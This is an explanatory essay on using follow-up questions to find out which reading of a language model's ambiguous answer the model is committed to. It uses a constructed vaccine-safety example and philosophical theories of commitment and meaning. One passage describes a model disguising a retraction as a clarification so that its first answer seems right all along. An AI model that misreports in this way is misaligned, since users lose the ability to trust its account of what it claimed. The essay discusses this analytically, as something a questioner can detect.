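# Follow-up clarification questions as a way to find out what a language model's answers commit to

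## Ambiguous answers and follow-up questions

A follow-up clarification question is one asked to find out which of several things an earlier answer meant. People ask each other such questions all the time ("Which Tuesday?"), and linguists, philosophers and survey researchers have studied how informative the replies are. Users and researchers now also ask them of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model will usually reply, but it is hard to tell whether the reply gives information about the first answer or merely adds a second one.

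In a constructed example, a parent is asking a model about whooping cough, and the conversation has mentioned two recent vaccines, one that the national programme adopted last year and one that regulators approved last month. The model then writes, "The new vaccine is safer for children." This sentence leaves three things open.

| What is open | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Which vaccine "the new vaccine" picks out (its referent) | The one the programme adopted last year | The one regulators approved last month |
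| What the comparison is with (the relation) | Safer than the old vaccine | Safer than it is for adults |
| What "safer" amounts to (its sense) | Fewer reactions of any kind | Fewer serious reactions |

Any option in one row can be combined with any option in the others, so the sentence has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 readings, or definite interpretations. In one reading, the vaccine approved last month causes fewer serious reactions in children than the old vaccine did. In another, the vaccine adopted last year causes fewer reactions of any kind in children than in adults. Three two-way questions, one for each row, are enough to identify a single reading, because each answer halves the number left.

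The choice of reading matters because some readings can be true while others are false or unproven. For example, many countries have replaced the older whole-cell whooping cough (pertussis) vaccine with an acellular one, which contains only purified parts of the bacterium. A review of the two, *Whole-Cell and Acellular Pertussis Vaccines*, cites evidence that fever was about nine times as likely after the older vaccine (relative risk 9.21). "Safer than the old vaccine" therefore has good support if it means fewer reactions. The claim about serious reactions is harder to support. These have been uncommon in randomised trials, according to *Acellular pertussis vaccines in diverse populations*, and trials of limited size cannot rule out rare risks.

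The comparison with adults can also depend on which reaction is counted. *Immunogenicity, Safety, and Immune Persistence of One Dose of SARS-CoV-2 Recombinant Adenovirus* reports a trial of one COVID-19 vaccine in which 46.3% of the children and adolescents had an adverse reaction of the kinds the researchers asked about, against 49.4% of the adults, a difference that was not statistically significant. But 31.8% of the younger group had a fever, against 12.4% of the adults, while pain at the injection site was more common in adults (28.7% against 16.9%). Someone who called that vaccine safer for children than for adults would be right about injection-site pain but wrong about fever. The eight readings are therefore a simplification, because "fewer reactions" can mean fewer overall or fewer of a particular kind.

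Regulators have dealt with unfinished comparisons of this sort in advertising. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Guides for the Use of Environmental Marketing Claims* (2012) gives the example of a company that advertises bathroom tiles with "20% more recycled content", which could mean more than its previous tiles or more than its competitors' tiles. The advertiser should have evidence for both interpretations, or else state the comparison. This makes the advertiser answerable for either reading, whichever one the copywriter had in mind. The parent, by contrast, asks a follow-up question to find out which reading this answer had, if it had one.

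A questioner usually can't list every possible reading of an answer. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) mentions an earlier count in which 5% of the sentences in one collection had at least 650,000 possible analyses when every way of ordering words like "every" and "some" was allowed. Since *n* two-way questions can separate at most 2<sup>*n*</sup> readings, isolating one of 650,000 would take twenty questions. In practice, people ask only about the differences that matter to them.

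### Ambiguity, vagueness and underspecification

Philosophers of language distinguish three ways a sentence can fail to settle something, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives an example of each. An expression is ambiguous when it has more than one meaning, like "bat", which can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. It is vague when it has borderline cases, like "bald", since some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not. It is underspecified when its meaning is clear but leaves out a detail, as when a man with sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto says he will visit one of his sisters.

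A single word can have all three properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of "child", which can mean either someone's offspring of any age or a young person. The second meaning has no sharp upper age limit, and the word covers both girls and boys. The "children" in the vaccine sentence are surely young people, but nobody can say exactly how young.

The three open points in the vaccine sentence may not all be ambiguities by the strict definition. "The new vaccine" is like "Jane's sister" when Jane has several sisters. People loosely call such phrases ambiguous, although no word in them has two meanings. "Safer" leaves out what the comparison is with. Linguists find it hard to decide questions such as whether "safer" also has two senses or one general sense that covers both mild and serious reactions. The parent can ask "safer than what?" without deciding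 this, and the everyday use of "ambiguous" is enough for her purposes.

The distinction between ambiguity and vagueness affects what a reply could be reporting. A speaker who has used an ambiguous word can say which of its ordinary meanings he had in mind. But a speaker who has used a vague word like "child" cannot make it literally mean anyone under eighteen just by intending it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, because the word does not have that precise meaning. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce built this into his 1902 definition of vagueness. He called a statement vague when there are possible cases about which it is uncertain whether the speaker, had he thought of them, would have counted them in or out, and when this uncertainty comes from the speaker's unsettled habits of language rather than the listener's ignorance. So if the parent asks whether "children"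 includes seventeen-year-olds and the model replies "Yes, anyone under eighteen", the reply draws a line, perhaps a sensible one, that the first answer did not contain.

A speaker who leaves a detail unspecified may or may not have already settled it. The man with three sisters may already have bought a ticket to Toronto, in which case he answers "Which one?" by reporting his plan. Or he may not have decided, and the question prompts him to decide. His original sentence is the same in both cases, and his reply quite possibly is too.

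### Three ways to ask

The parent can word her question in at least three ways. Suppose she wants to know whether the comparison is with the old vaccine or with adults.

An open question, such as "What do you mean by 'safer for children'?", has the advantage of not suggesting any reading to the respondent. But the reply may be no clearer than the original answer. For example, "It has a better safety profile in younger patients" has the same two readings.

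A forced-choice question lists the possible readings and asks for one of them: "Do you mean safer than the old vaccine, or safer than it is for adults?" The reply will be easy to interpret if the options are good. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) says that a valid clarification of a question must have only one correct answer, which must also be a correct answer to the original question. The paper's example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", which has two correct answers, Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. Asking who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 film is precise but changes the subject. Similarly, each option in a forced choice should have a single reading, and the original sentence should allow that reading. "Do you mean that it contains less preservative?" fails the second test because containing less preservative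 would be a reason why the vaccine is safer, not part of what the sentence says.

A forced choice risks offering readings the respondent might never have considered. Liu and colleagues showed crowdworkers ambiguous sentences with a list of candidate interpretations. The workers marked the genuine ones as possible 96.7% of the time, but they also accepted 46.7% of the decoys, which were made by machine-translating the sentence into Yorùbá and back. Some decoys were probably fair paraphrases, and the workers were judging other people's sentences, so the figure doesn't directly measure how speakers respond when asked about their own words. Still, it is a small piece of evidence that people readily accept readings offered to them.

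An entailment probe is a question that doesn't name the two readings but has a different answer under each, because different things follow from them. For the vaccine sentence, one could ask, "Could a trial that enrolled only children be enough to show that this is true?" If the comparison is with the old vaccine, the answer is yes, because such a trial can give one vaccine to half the children and the other to the rest. If the comparison is with adults, the answer is no, because data on adults are also needed. The question mentions neither adults nor the old vaccine, so the respondent cannot simply pick the option that sounds better.

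In building their dataset, Liu and colleagues counted a sentence as ambiguous if its readings differed in what followed from them, and did not try to list every meaning. When nine crowdworkers judged whether "John and Anna are married" contradicts "John and Anna are not a couple", four said that it does and five that it leaves the matter open. Once the sentence read "married to each other", all nine saw a contradiction. Across the ambiguous examples, agreement between workers rose from 0.12 to 0.67 after the researchers spelled out the readings, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Much of the apparent disagreement came from workers judging different readings.

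A probe relies on the respondent to work out what follows from its earlier answer. A model that knows little about clinical trials might get the trial question wrong on either reading, and the questioner would then mistake a bad inference for a different meaning. A guess on a yes-or-no question is also right half the time, so a single probe provides little evidence.

### How a model produces its reply

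Only a little about language models is needed to see why their replies to such questions are hard to interpret. For any input, a model defines a probability distribution over possible replies, and the reply that the user sees is one draw from it, which is how Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, describe the process. If the parent had asked the same thing again, she might have got a different sentence. With *q* for her question and *a* for the model's answer, one can write

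*a* ~ *P*( · | *q* ),

where "~" means "is a draw from" and the bar means "given".

When she follows up with a clarification question *f*, the program sends the model the whole conversation so far. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, use notation of this kind, in which a later reply depends on the user's query, the model's first response and what the user said next. Here the reply *r* is

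*r* ~ *P*( · | *q*, *a*, *f* ).

The first answer appears in this formula as text. The model has no separate memory of producing it, and if someone else had typed "The new vaccine is safer for children" into the model's side of the conversation, the input would be the same. When the model explains its answer, it is therefore interpreting a written sentence, much as the parent is. Many current models also write out some reasoning before they answer, and this may contain the missing words "than the old vaccine". That reasoning can help the model explain its answer, but only if the program keeps it in the input.

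A model's earlier answers also influence its later ones. If the parent asks her three questions in one conversation, the reply to the first becomes part of the input for the second. A model that has just written "than the old vaccine" will tend to stay consistent with that, whether or not the original sentence had anything to do with the old vaccine. She can avoid this by asking each question in a new conversation, where the model sees none of its earlier answers. Some products keep notes about a user between conversations, so she has to switch these off first. She can then repeat the original question to test whether the model tends to give an equivalent answer, or paste in the vaccine sentence without saying who wrote it and ask what it means, to test how the model tends to interpret it.

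### Reporting a reading or choosing one

Any evidence has to distinguish between two possibilities. The first answer may already have had a definite reading, which the model reports when asked the follow-up question. Or the first answer may have left the matter open, and the model picks a reading when asked. The parent sees the same reply, "I meant safer than the old vaccine," in both cases.

Repeating the question helps to some extent. Suppose she makes twenty copies of the conversation, all ending just after the vaccine sentence, and asks the forced-choice question once in each. If eleven replies say "than the old vaccine" and nine say "than for adults", the text did not settle the comparison, at least for this model. A particular reading might still have influenced the model when it wrote the sentence, but the sentence does not preserve that reading, and no single reply can count as a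 report of it.

Twenty identical replies would be more convincing, but they have several possible explanations. One is that the conversation had fixed the reading, for instance because the parent asked about switching from the old vaccine. Another is that the model interprets every sentence of this form the same way, whatever came before. Baan and colleagues suspect something like this in question answering, where models sometimes seemed to presuppose one prominent interpretation so strongly that they ignored a rewording that asked for another. A third is that the model lacks the information to give any other answer. Tang and colleagues distinguish the answers that a question allows from those that a particular model can give. A model that has only encountered the 2016 *Jungle Book* will name Scarlett Johansson every time without choosing between two films. Similarly, a model with no information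 comparing children with adults may answer "than the old vaccine" all twenty times because it has no other answer to give.

Most research on clarification studies the reverse case, in which the model questions its user. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which the system identifies an ambiguity in the user's request, asks for the missing information and then answers. The user's intention exists before the system asks about it. In the experiments of Baan and colleagues, a second model played the user, and the researchers gave it a specific intention that they hid from the model under test. A clarifying question was good if it recovered that intention. When a person questions a model about an answer it has already written, there is no known intention to check the reply against, because nobody can assign one after the fact. The person also has to notice the ambiguity,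 because models rarely point one out by default.

The two possibilities can apply to different parts of the same answer. The parent's earlier messages may have shown which vaccine she meant and that she was comparing it with the old one, while nothing in the conversation indicated whether "safer" referred to sore arms or hospital admissions. The model would then be reporting what it had meant when it answered two of her three questions and making a fresh choice when it answered the third, all in the same confident tone. Whether a model can be committed to any of these readings, in the sense that others may hold it to them, is a separate question that depends on what a commitment is.

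## Theories of commitment and whether a language model can have one

The word "commitment" can refer to what must be the case for a text to be true, or to what other people may demand of whoever produced it. An anonymous notice that a bridge is closed has a clear commitment of the first kind, since it is true only if the bridge is closed, but nobody knows whom to hold to it. When the parent asks which reading the model was committed to, the answer may depend on which kind of commitment she means.

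### What has to exist for a text to be true

In his 1948 essay "On What There Is", the American philosopher W. V. Quine proposed that a theory is committed to the existence of whatever its variables must be able to refer to if the theory is to be true. A theory here can be any set of sentences, or just one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Commitment* explains that one applies this test by first rewriting the theory in the notation of logic. "There are electrons" becomes ∃*x* Electron(*x*), or "there is at least one *x* that is an electron". This is true only if *x* can refer to an electron, so the theory is committed to electrons. Similarly, ∃*x* Elephant(*x*) is committed to elephants, though not to any particular elephant.

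Two readings of the vaccine sentence turn out to have different commitments. In simplified form they are:

∃*x* ∃*y* ( New(*x*) ∧ Old(*y*) ∧ SaferForChildren(*x*, *y*) )

∃*x* ( New(*x*) ∧ SaferForChildrenThanForAdults(*x*) )

The comparison with the old vaccine requires two vaccines, while the comparison with adults requires only one, so the parent can ask another entailment probe, "Could your sentence be true if there had never been an earlier vaccine?"

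She can't use Quine's criterion to decide which formula to write down, because it applies only to sentences that already have an interpretation. Quine sometimes used a wider version for ordinary language, in which a theory is committed to a kind of thing only if every acceptable paraphrase into logic is committed to it. If both formulas are acceptable paraphrases of the vaccine sentence, the sentence is committed to a new vaccine but not to an old one.

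False sentences cause a technical problem that matters for language models, which sometimes cite trials that never took place. Suppose a theory is committed to things of kind *K* if every collection of existing things that makes the theory true contains a *K*. No collection of existing things makes "There are centaurs" true, so the condition holds trivially for any *K*, and the sentence is committed to centaurs, unicorns and everything else. A sentence about an invented trial should be committed to that trial and not to unicorns. To get that result, one has to ask what would exist if the sentence were true.

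Quine applied his criterion to theories first, and to people only through the theories they accept. This makes it the easiest of the accounts to apply to a model, because a text has its commitments whether or not its producer accepts it. Köhler and Neuhaus have adapted the idea to texts that ChatGPT writes. On this account, a reply to a follow-up question is a second text with its own commitments, which the questioner can compare with those of the first.

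### Whether a paraphrase can remove a commitment

Quine also thought people could avoid an unwanted commitment by rewording. For example, "There are three holes in this piece of cheese" seems to require that holes exist. Someone who doubts that holes are things can instead say, "This piece of cheese is triply perforate." Peter van Inwagen uses this example in discussing a classic objection by William Alston.

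Alston argued in 1958 that if a sentence and its paraphrase mean the same, then anyone who asserts one also asserts the other and takes on the same commitments. Rewording a sentence about holes with "triply perforate" therefore doesn't show that the original wasn't committed to holes, because it could equally show that "triply perforate" is a disguised way of mentioning them. If the sentences differ in meaning, the speaker has made a new claim and the old one still stands. In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine held that a paraphrase doesn't have to mean the same as the original, but only has to serve the purpose for which the speaker used it. This avoids Alston's objection, but it makes the paraphrase a replacement, from which we learn what the speaker is content to say now.

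A clarifying reply can rule out commitments that a paraphrase of this kind cannot, because an ambiguous sentence may carry a commitment on one reading but not on another. If the model replies that it was comparing children with adults, it can consistently deny being committed to the existence of an old vaccine. But it cannot deny being committed to the existence of the new vaccine, which every reading requires. If it replies, "I only meant that vaccines in general are improving," Alston's objection applies in full, and the parent can treat the reply as a change of claim.

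### Keeping a list of commitments

In *Fallacies* (1970), the Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin treated dialogue as a game with rules, in which each participant has a commitment store, a running list of statements that the others can hold them to. A statement enters the store when the participant says or accepts it and stays there until they take it back, whether or not they believe it.

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) applies a system of this type to dialogues with language models. A "claim" adds a statement to the speaker's store, "since" adds supporting premises, "concede" adds something the opponent has said, and "retract" removes a statement. A participant who retracts their initial claim, or concedes the opponent's, ends the dialogue.

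In the vaccine conversation, the model's first answer is a claim, so its store contains "The new vaccine is safer for children." The parent then asks what the vaccine is being compared with, what evidence there is, and whether the trials also found fewer serious reactions.

| The model's reply | Effect on the store | What the store then contains |
|---|---|---|
| The comparison is with the old vaccine | Narrows the first statement | The new vaccine is safer for children than the old one |
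| Trials found fewer fevers | Adds a premise | The narrowed statement, plus the finding about fevers |
| The trials were too small to show fewer serious reactions, so it can only stand by the finding about fevers | Withdraws the narrowed statement | Only the finding about fevers |

None of the four moves narrows an earlier statement, so how we classify the first row depends on how we record the ambiguous sentence. Let *O* be the comparison with the old vaccine and *A* the comparison with adults. We could cautiously record the sentence as "*O* or *A*". When the model replies that it meant *O*, it then takes on a new, stronger commitment. Or we could assume that the model meant *O* from the start, in which case the commitment was always *O* and the reply only corrects our record of it. Both methods end with the same store, so the store alone cannot show whether the reply reported an existing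 commitment or made a new one.

In *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe give each participant's commitment store a "dark side", which holds commitments that are not on public view and that the participant may not be aware of. Persistent questioning can bring these commitments into the open, which Walton and Krabbe counted as one of the benefits of arguing. Their account fits people who discover, under questioning, a principle they have relied on for years. But it assumes that the commitments existed before the questioning began, which is in doubt for a language model.

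Another difficulty is that a model can present a retraction as a clarification. In the last row of the table, it could have answered, "By 'safer' I only meant fewer fevers." Its store would have contained the same finding, but the reply would have implied that the first answer was right all along instead of admitting that it claimed too much. A speaker has a reason to do this when retraction is penalized, as in a game that ends when someone retracts. The parent can look for this by checking whether the first answer would have been a natural way to express the meaning the model later gives it.

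Automatic bookkeeping can also lose a clarification. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, a language model maintains the commitment stores and discards a new claim if it classifies the claim as identical or similar in meaning to one already stored. A reply that narrows an earlier statement is bound to resemble it. If the bookkeeping model matches "safer than the old vaccine" to "safer", the store will keep only the ambiguous statement.

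In court, the people keeping track of a speaker's commitments have a stake in the result. In *Strategic Dialogue Assessment*, Zheng, Li and Beaver (2026) study cross-examinations from American trials, including that of Richard Ofshe, a defence expert on police coercion at the West Memphis Three trials in 1994. The prosecutor asked him how many states and how many courts had refused to accept him as an expert. Ofshe answered that no state ever had. The prosecutor repeated, "How many courts?", and Ofshe then described one case in which a court had rejected a line of testimony that depended on his. His second reply added a commitment and left his first statement intact. A listener could easily have inferred from the first statement that no court had refused him either, and psychologists have run experiments on when listeners hold speakers to such inferences.

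Zheng and colleagues start from an earlier scoring formula, in which an imagined jury gives speaker *i* a score for turn *k*:

score = (COH + RES) × CONS × *P*(Good) × win.

COH is 1 if the turn connects with the conversation so far and −1 if it doesn't, and RES is scored the same way for the turn just before it. CONS is 1 if the turn is consistent with the speaker's earlier commitments and 0 if it contradicts them. *P*(Good) is the speaker's credibility, and "win" is how well the turn fits a path to winning. Because the terms are multiplied, a contradiction reduces the score to zero however relevant the reply is. The formula makes it rational for Ofshe to qualify his first answer without contradicting it, but it does not measure whether he had the qualification in mind when he gave that answer. Zheng and colleagues also found the formula too coarse to capture the damage an honest admission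 can do, and they score the benefits and penalties of each turn separately.

### Commitments and the right to make them

In Robert Brandom's account in *Making It Explicit* (1994), keeping track of commitments gives language its meaning. According to Enzo Fenoglio's summary in *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), asserting something means undertaking a commitment, and understanding an assertion means tracking what follows from it and assessing whether the speaker is entitled to it, which requires good enough reasons. Brandom calls this scorekeeping, and everyone in a conversation does it for everyone else.

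Entitlement gives the parent a practical reason to ask her follow-up question. Once the model clarifies its answer, she knows which evidence to demand. If the model then offers the wrong kind of evidence for the reading it has just chosen, she has reason to doubt that choice.

A speaker can also commit to more than the evidence supports. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) uses Brandom's account to explain that this is harmful in model-written text because a reader may use the stronger claim as a premise for further reasoning. If the evidence shows only that the new vaccine causes fewer fevers, a parent who reads "safer" might conclude that it also leads to fewer hospital admissions, and the model will not be available to justify that conclusion.

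Scorekeepers can disagree, because each works from their own understanding of what was said. "I meant fewer fevers" is therefore another move for the parent to assess, and she does not have to accept that it settles what the original sentence meant. In the Federal Trade Commission's tile example, the advertiser's intention didn't settle what the ad meant either.

### Barring the disputed word

David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), offers a method for finding out whether people disagree about the facts or only about a word. He begins with a story from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and some people argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its side, then behind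 it. Everyone agrees on how the man and the squirrel moved. Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression in it means.

His method is to bar the parties from using the expression and have them look for a sentence that is part of the original dispute and that they still disagree about. If they find one, the dispute was not only about the word. If they can't, it was probably only about the word, although they may also have run out of words to state the disagreement.

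Suppose two doctors disagree about whether the COVID-19 vaccine in the previous section's trial is safer for children than for adults. Both accept the trial's findings on fever and injection-site pain, one of which favored children and the other adults. They agree to continue without using "safe" or any synonym. If they then have nothing left to argue about, their dispute was verbal. But one may regard a child's fever as a reason to delay vaccination, while the other sees it as a minor inconvenience. They can state this disagreement without the word "safer", and defining the word won't settle it.

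The method needs two parties, but the parent can use two fresh sessions with the model. Suppose the model writes in one session that a vaccine is safer for children and in another that it is not. She bars the word "safer" in both and asks the same questions about fevers, sore arms and hospital admissions. If the answers match, the two sessions probably differed only in how they used the word. If one answer is that the vaccine causes more fevers and the other is that it causes fewer, the answers conflict about a fact, and asking what the model meant by "safer" will not reconcile them. Even matching answers would not show which sense of "safer", if any, shaped either original sentence.

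Chalmers gives two reasons for caution about asking speakers to define their words. First, people can use a word meaningfully without being able to define it, so a poor definition does not show that the word had no definite sense. Second, a speaker can be wrong about what his own word means. In one of Chalmers's examples, someone says "Sue lied" because he believes that any false statement is a lie, and changes his mind after thinking about what lying is. If a listener had asked him what he meant, he might have answered, "She said something false." He would have been reporting his belief about the word honestly, but Chalmers allows that he was using "lie" for the same concept as everyone else, so even a person's sincere reply about meaning can be mistaken.

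### Whether a model's outputs mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that the parent's question about meaning has no true answer. They say that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if there are certain intentions behind them, and that language models lack those intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye use ambiguous sentences to defend the claim about intentions. Sita sees something stuck in a window, believes it is the flying animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." The object is a piece of sports equipment, as everyone else can see. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false, even though her listeners would naturally interpret it as something true. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant. The example also counts against recording a person's ambiguous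 statement as "one reading or the other", since Sita would then have said something true. And if she had known only that the object was one kind of bat or the other, saying the sentence would have been odd.

The same goes for unfinished comparisons. "Malik is quite tall" may be true of a 130 cm five-year-old, but only if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds. Hattiangadi and Schoubye then extend the argument to all words. Sounds and marks have no meaning in themselves, and a speaker's intentions and beliefs connect them to the conventions of a particular language. "Boot" can mean part of a car in British English but not in Canadian English, so what a speaker means by it depends on which variety she is using. These intentions do not have to be conscious, as long as a speaker's thought about an animal explains why she says "bat".

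The case against models having even unconscious intentions is easier to dispute. Models convert text into vectors, or lists of numbers, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that "bat" has the same vector whether it means the animal or the sports equipment. This is true of the vector that first enters the network, but later layers modify it according to the surrounding text. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, cite work on BERT, an earlier language model, in which the vectors for an ambiguous word clustered by sense. A model can therefore represent which sense fits the context. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that a cluster of vectors needs interpretation as much as the word did.

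They also imagine a community whose language has the same sentences as English but very different meanings. If the statistical patterns in its writing were the same, a model trained on it would have the same weights and outputs as one trained on English. By the same reasoning, it would give the same replies to every follow-up question, so the questions could not reveal which language it was using. The argument depends heavily on the patterns being the same, but people who meant different things by their sentences would ordinarily write different ones.

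On this view, a reply such as "I meant safer than the old vaccine" is neither a correct nor an incorrect report of what the first answer meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye still think models can be useful sources of knowledge. They say readers give the outputs an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker produced them. If someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and it names bats, a sensible reader takes "bat" to mean the animal, because this makes the answer relevant and likely to be informative. A follow-up question can similarly help the parent choose a useful ersatz meaning, which she can then check against the evidence on vaccines, whether or not the model meant it.

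The parent might also discover a human intention behind the sentence. When discussing "tall", Hattiangadi and Schoubye set aside cases where the model relies on an earlier message from the user. If the parent had made clear that she was deciding whether to switch from the old vaccine, her intention might supply the comparison. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also accept that a photocopy of a book keeps the author's meaning. If the model had copied its sentence from a health agency's leaflet, the parent could find the leaflet and ask the agency what it meant.

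### Whether a word's history is enough

Mandelkern and Linzen give reasons to think that a model's words can refer to things the model knows very little about. They compare two ways of producing the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". If ants happen to trace it in the sand, it means nothing. But suppose Luke, a logic student who has never heard of Peano, reads a short article consisting only of that false claim and sends the sentence as a text message. Kurt Gödel proved the result, so the only description Luke has of Peano fits Gödel instead. Luke has still said something false about Peano, because he picked up the name from the article and other people's use of it traces back to Peano.

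The text used to train a model also has a history of this kind. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude, without claiming to have proved it, that models may be more like Luke than like the ants. One possible obstacle is that a speaker may need to intend to use a word as the community does. Mandelkern and Linzen think this intention would have to be implicit and undemanding enough for a small child to have, and they leave open whether models have it. They also distinguish whether a model's words refer from whether the model itself refers to anything.

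Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism* (2025), replies that history alone cannot explain reference. The use of "water" traces back to encounters with H₂O, but every such encounter was also an encounter with oxygen, so history does not explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen. Saying that ordinary speakers defer to chemists does not solve this, since chemists themselves use "water" differently depending on the experiment. Ordinary water will do for a warm bath but may not for a study that is sensitive to isotopes. Ostertag points out that Saul Kripke, whose work inspired the historical approach, required each person who learns a name to intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. Ostertag sees no barrier in principle to models' words referring if models can have such intentions, or if reference does not need them.

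If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, a follow-up question can uncover what a model associates with a word, but this may differ from what the word refers to. Asked who he means by "Peano", Luke would say, "The man who proved that arithmetic is incomplete." That describes Gödel, although Luke's word referred to Peano. Likewise, a model that describes the pertussis vaccine wrongly could still have been referring to it. The parent should therefore be careful about treating the model's description as a definition.

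Follow-up questions can do more for words with several senses. In "Kim won't eat the kiwi", the last word could mean a fruit or a bird, and Mandelkern and Linzen think one can often find out which sense it has without appealing to intentions. One can examine the word's vector, check whether the model gives a high probability to the names of other birds in the same position, or read the neighbouring sentences. A follow-up question produces more neighbouring text, though the model writes it after the original sentence. None of these methods would help if the sentence and its context suited both senses equally well.

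The history of the word "vaccine" may explain why it refers to vaccines, but not which of two recent ones "the new vaccine" refers to in the vaccine sentence, or whether "safer" compares it with an older vaccine. Those depend on the particular conversation. A reader could accept everything Mandelkern and Linzen say about reference and still think the model's answer made no definite comparison.

### Whether only people keep score

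Even if a model's words have meanings, the model may not be asserting anything with them. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) lists several philosophers who think that chatbots do make assertions. Bernard Williams's account of assertion supports the opposing view. He tied assertion to deciding to say something that may or may not match what one believes, so if models cannot decide or believe, they cannot assert. A possible compromise is that models make "quasi-assertions", which pass on information much as assertions do, but without the beliefs and decisions. The parent could then still ask which information the vaccine sentence passes on, and a stable answer would be some evidence of this, but she could not accuse the model of insincerity if the answer changed.

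Fenoglio argues that people do all the scorekeeping in a conversation with a model. People decide whether an output is correct, people are accountable when someone acts on it, and an output has no standing in the conversation until a person takes it up. He does not think more capable models will change this. In his view, to undertake a commitment is to occupy a position among others who can challenge you, sanction you and withdraw your right to be believed, and no test of behaviour could show that a model occupies such a position. This includes experiments in which researchers insert a concept into a model's internal activity and the model sometimes reports it. Fenoglio accepts that models have a limited and unreliable ability to report their internal states, but he treats it as a causal connection between state and report, which is not yet a commitment.

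Because Fenoglio's criterion deliberately excludes behavioural evidence, a model that answered every follow-up question consistently would be no closer to meeting it. That makes the view hard to test. Also, if human practice confers standing, a community might be able to give it to models by deciding to hold them to what they say. The store-keeping program in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* already has one model record another's claims and retractions, although Fenoglio would presumably say that the record matters only once people use it. He leaves open whether future institutions could make a model a real participant.

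On his account, a follow-up reply could still be informative even if it committed the model to nothing. If it correctly reported an internal state, the parent would learn something about how the first answer came about. She can also ask someone who can make a commitment. If a clinic runs the chatbot, she can ask the clinic whether it stands by the sentence as a claim about serious reactions, and hold the clinic to its answer.

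## Linguistic tests and records of real clarification

Holding a clinic to the vaccine sentence requires knowing which claims the sentence could express. Linguists test for this by placing an expression where it can keep only one of its meanings, or by describing a situation and asking whether a sentence is true in it. They have also studied recorded conversations to see when people ask what somebody meant and how they word the question.

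### The identity test

*Ambiguity Tests and How to Fail Them* (Zwicky and Sadock, 1975) describes the tests that linguists were using to distinguish ambiguous sentences from those that only leave out details. "They saw her duck" is ambiguous, because "duck" can be a bird or a movement. "My sister is the Ruritanian Secretary of State" only leaves out details, such as whether the appointment is new or old.

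They warn against trying to show that a sentence is ambiguous by adding words to it. "She wore a sweater" can become "She wore a white sweater", but the extra word only supplies missing information. Likewise, if a model expands "safer" into "safer than the old vaccine", that doesn't show that the original sentence had a separate reading with those words in it.

The identity test checks whether a phrase used once for two things can have a different meaning for each. "Morton tossed down his lunch" can mean that he ate it quickly or that he threw it on the ground, and so can the same sentence about Oliver. If the two men's actions could vary independently, "Morton and Oliver tossed down their lunches" would have four interpretations. Except as a joke, it has only two, in which both men ate their lunches or both threw them. "Tossed down" is ambiguous because it has to keep a single meaning for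 both men. By contrast, "My sister is the Ruritanian Secretary of State and a prominent composer" allows all four combinations of long-standing and recent roles. For example, she may have held the post for years and become prominent last week.

The parent could try the sentence "The new vaccine is safer for children, and so is the new cough medicine." Most readers would probably find it strained to read this as comparing the vaccine with its predecessor and the cough medicine with its effects on adults. If so, the comparison is not just an unmentioned detail like the date of the sister's appointment. But the result would not show that "safer" is strictly ambiguous because, as Liebesman and Magidor (2022) point out in *Ambiguity Tests, Polysemy, and Copredication*, such tests detect any expression whose contribution changes from one use to another, including context-dependent ones.

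The identity test doesn't work when one meaning includes the other. "Dog" can mean any canine or, among breeders, only a male one. If it has both meanings, "I saw a dog, and so did Harold" should lack the mixed interpretations, in which one of us saw a male and the other saw a canine of either sex. But any situation that fits a mixed interpretation also fits the one in which we both saw canines, so judgements about the sentence can't show whether the mixed interpretations are missing. For these cases, Zwicky and Sadock test for contradiction instead. "That dog isn't a dog; it's a bitch" makes sense, but "That lion isn't a lion; it's a lioness" does not, which suggests that "dog" has a second, narrower meaning and "lion" doesn't.

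### Judging a sentence in a described situation

The parent can also invent trial results and ask whether the vaccine sentence is true of them. In these two imaginary trials, the numbers show how many of every 100 vaccinated children or adults had a fever, which was the only reaction anyone had.

| | Children, new vaccine | Children, old vaccine | Adults, new vaccine | "Safer than the old vaccine" | "Safer than for adults" |
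|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial 1 | 10 | 20 | 5 | True | False |
| Trial 2 | 10 | 5 | 20 | False | True |

Someone who calls the sentence true of Trial 1 must be able to interpret it as a comparison with the old vaccine. If they also call it true of Trial 2, they can interpret it both ways. They never have to explain the sentence, so psychologists can use the method even with young children. An experimenter acts out a story with toys, a puppet says what happened, and the child says whether the puppet is right.

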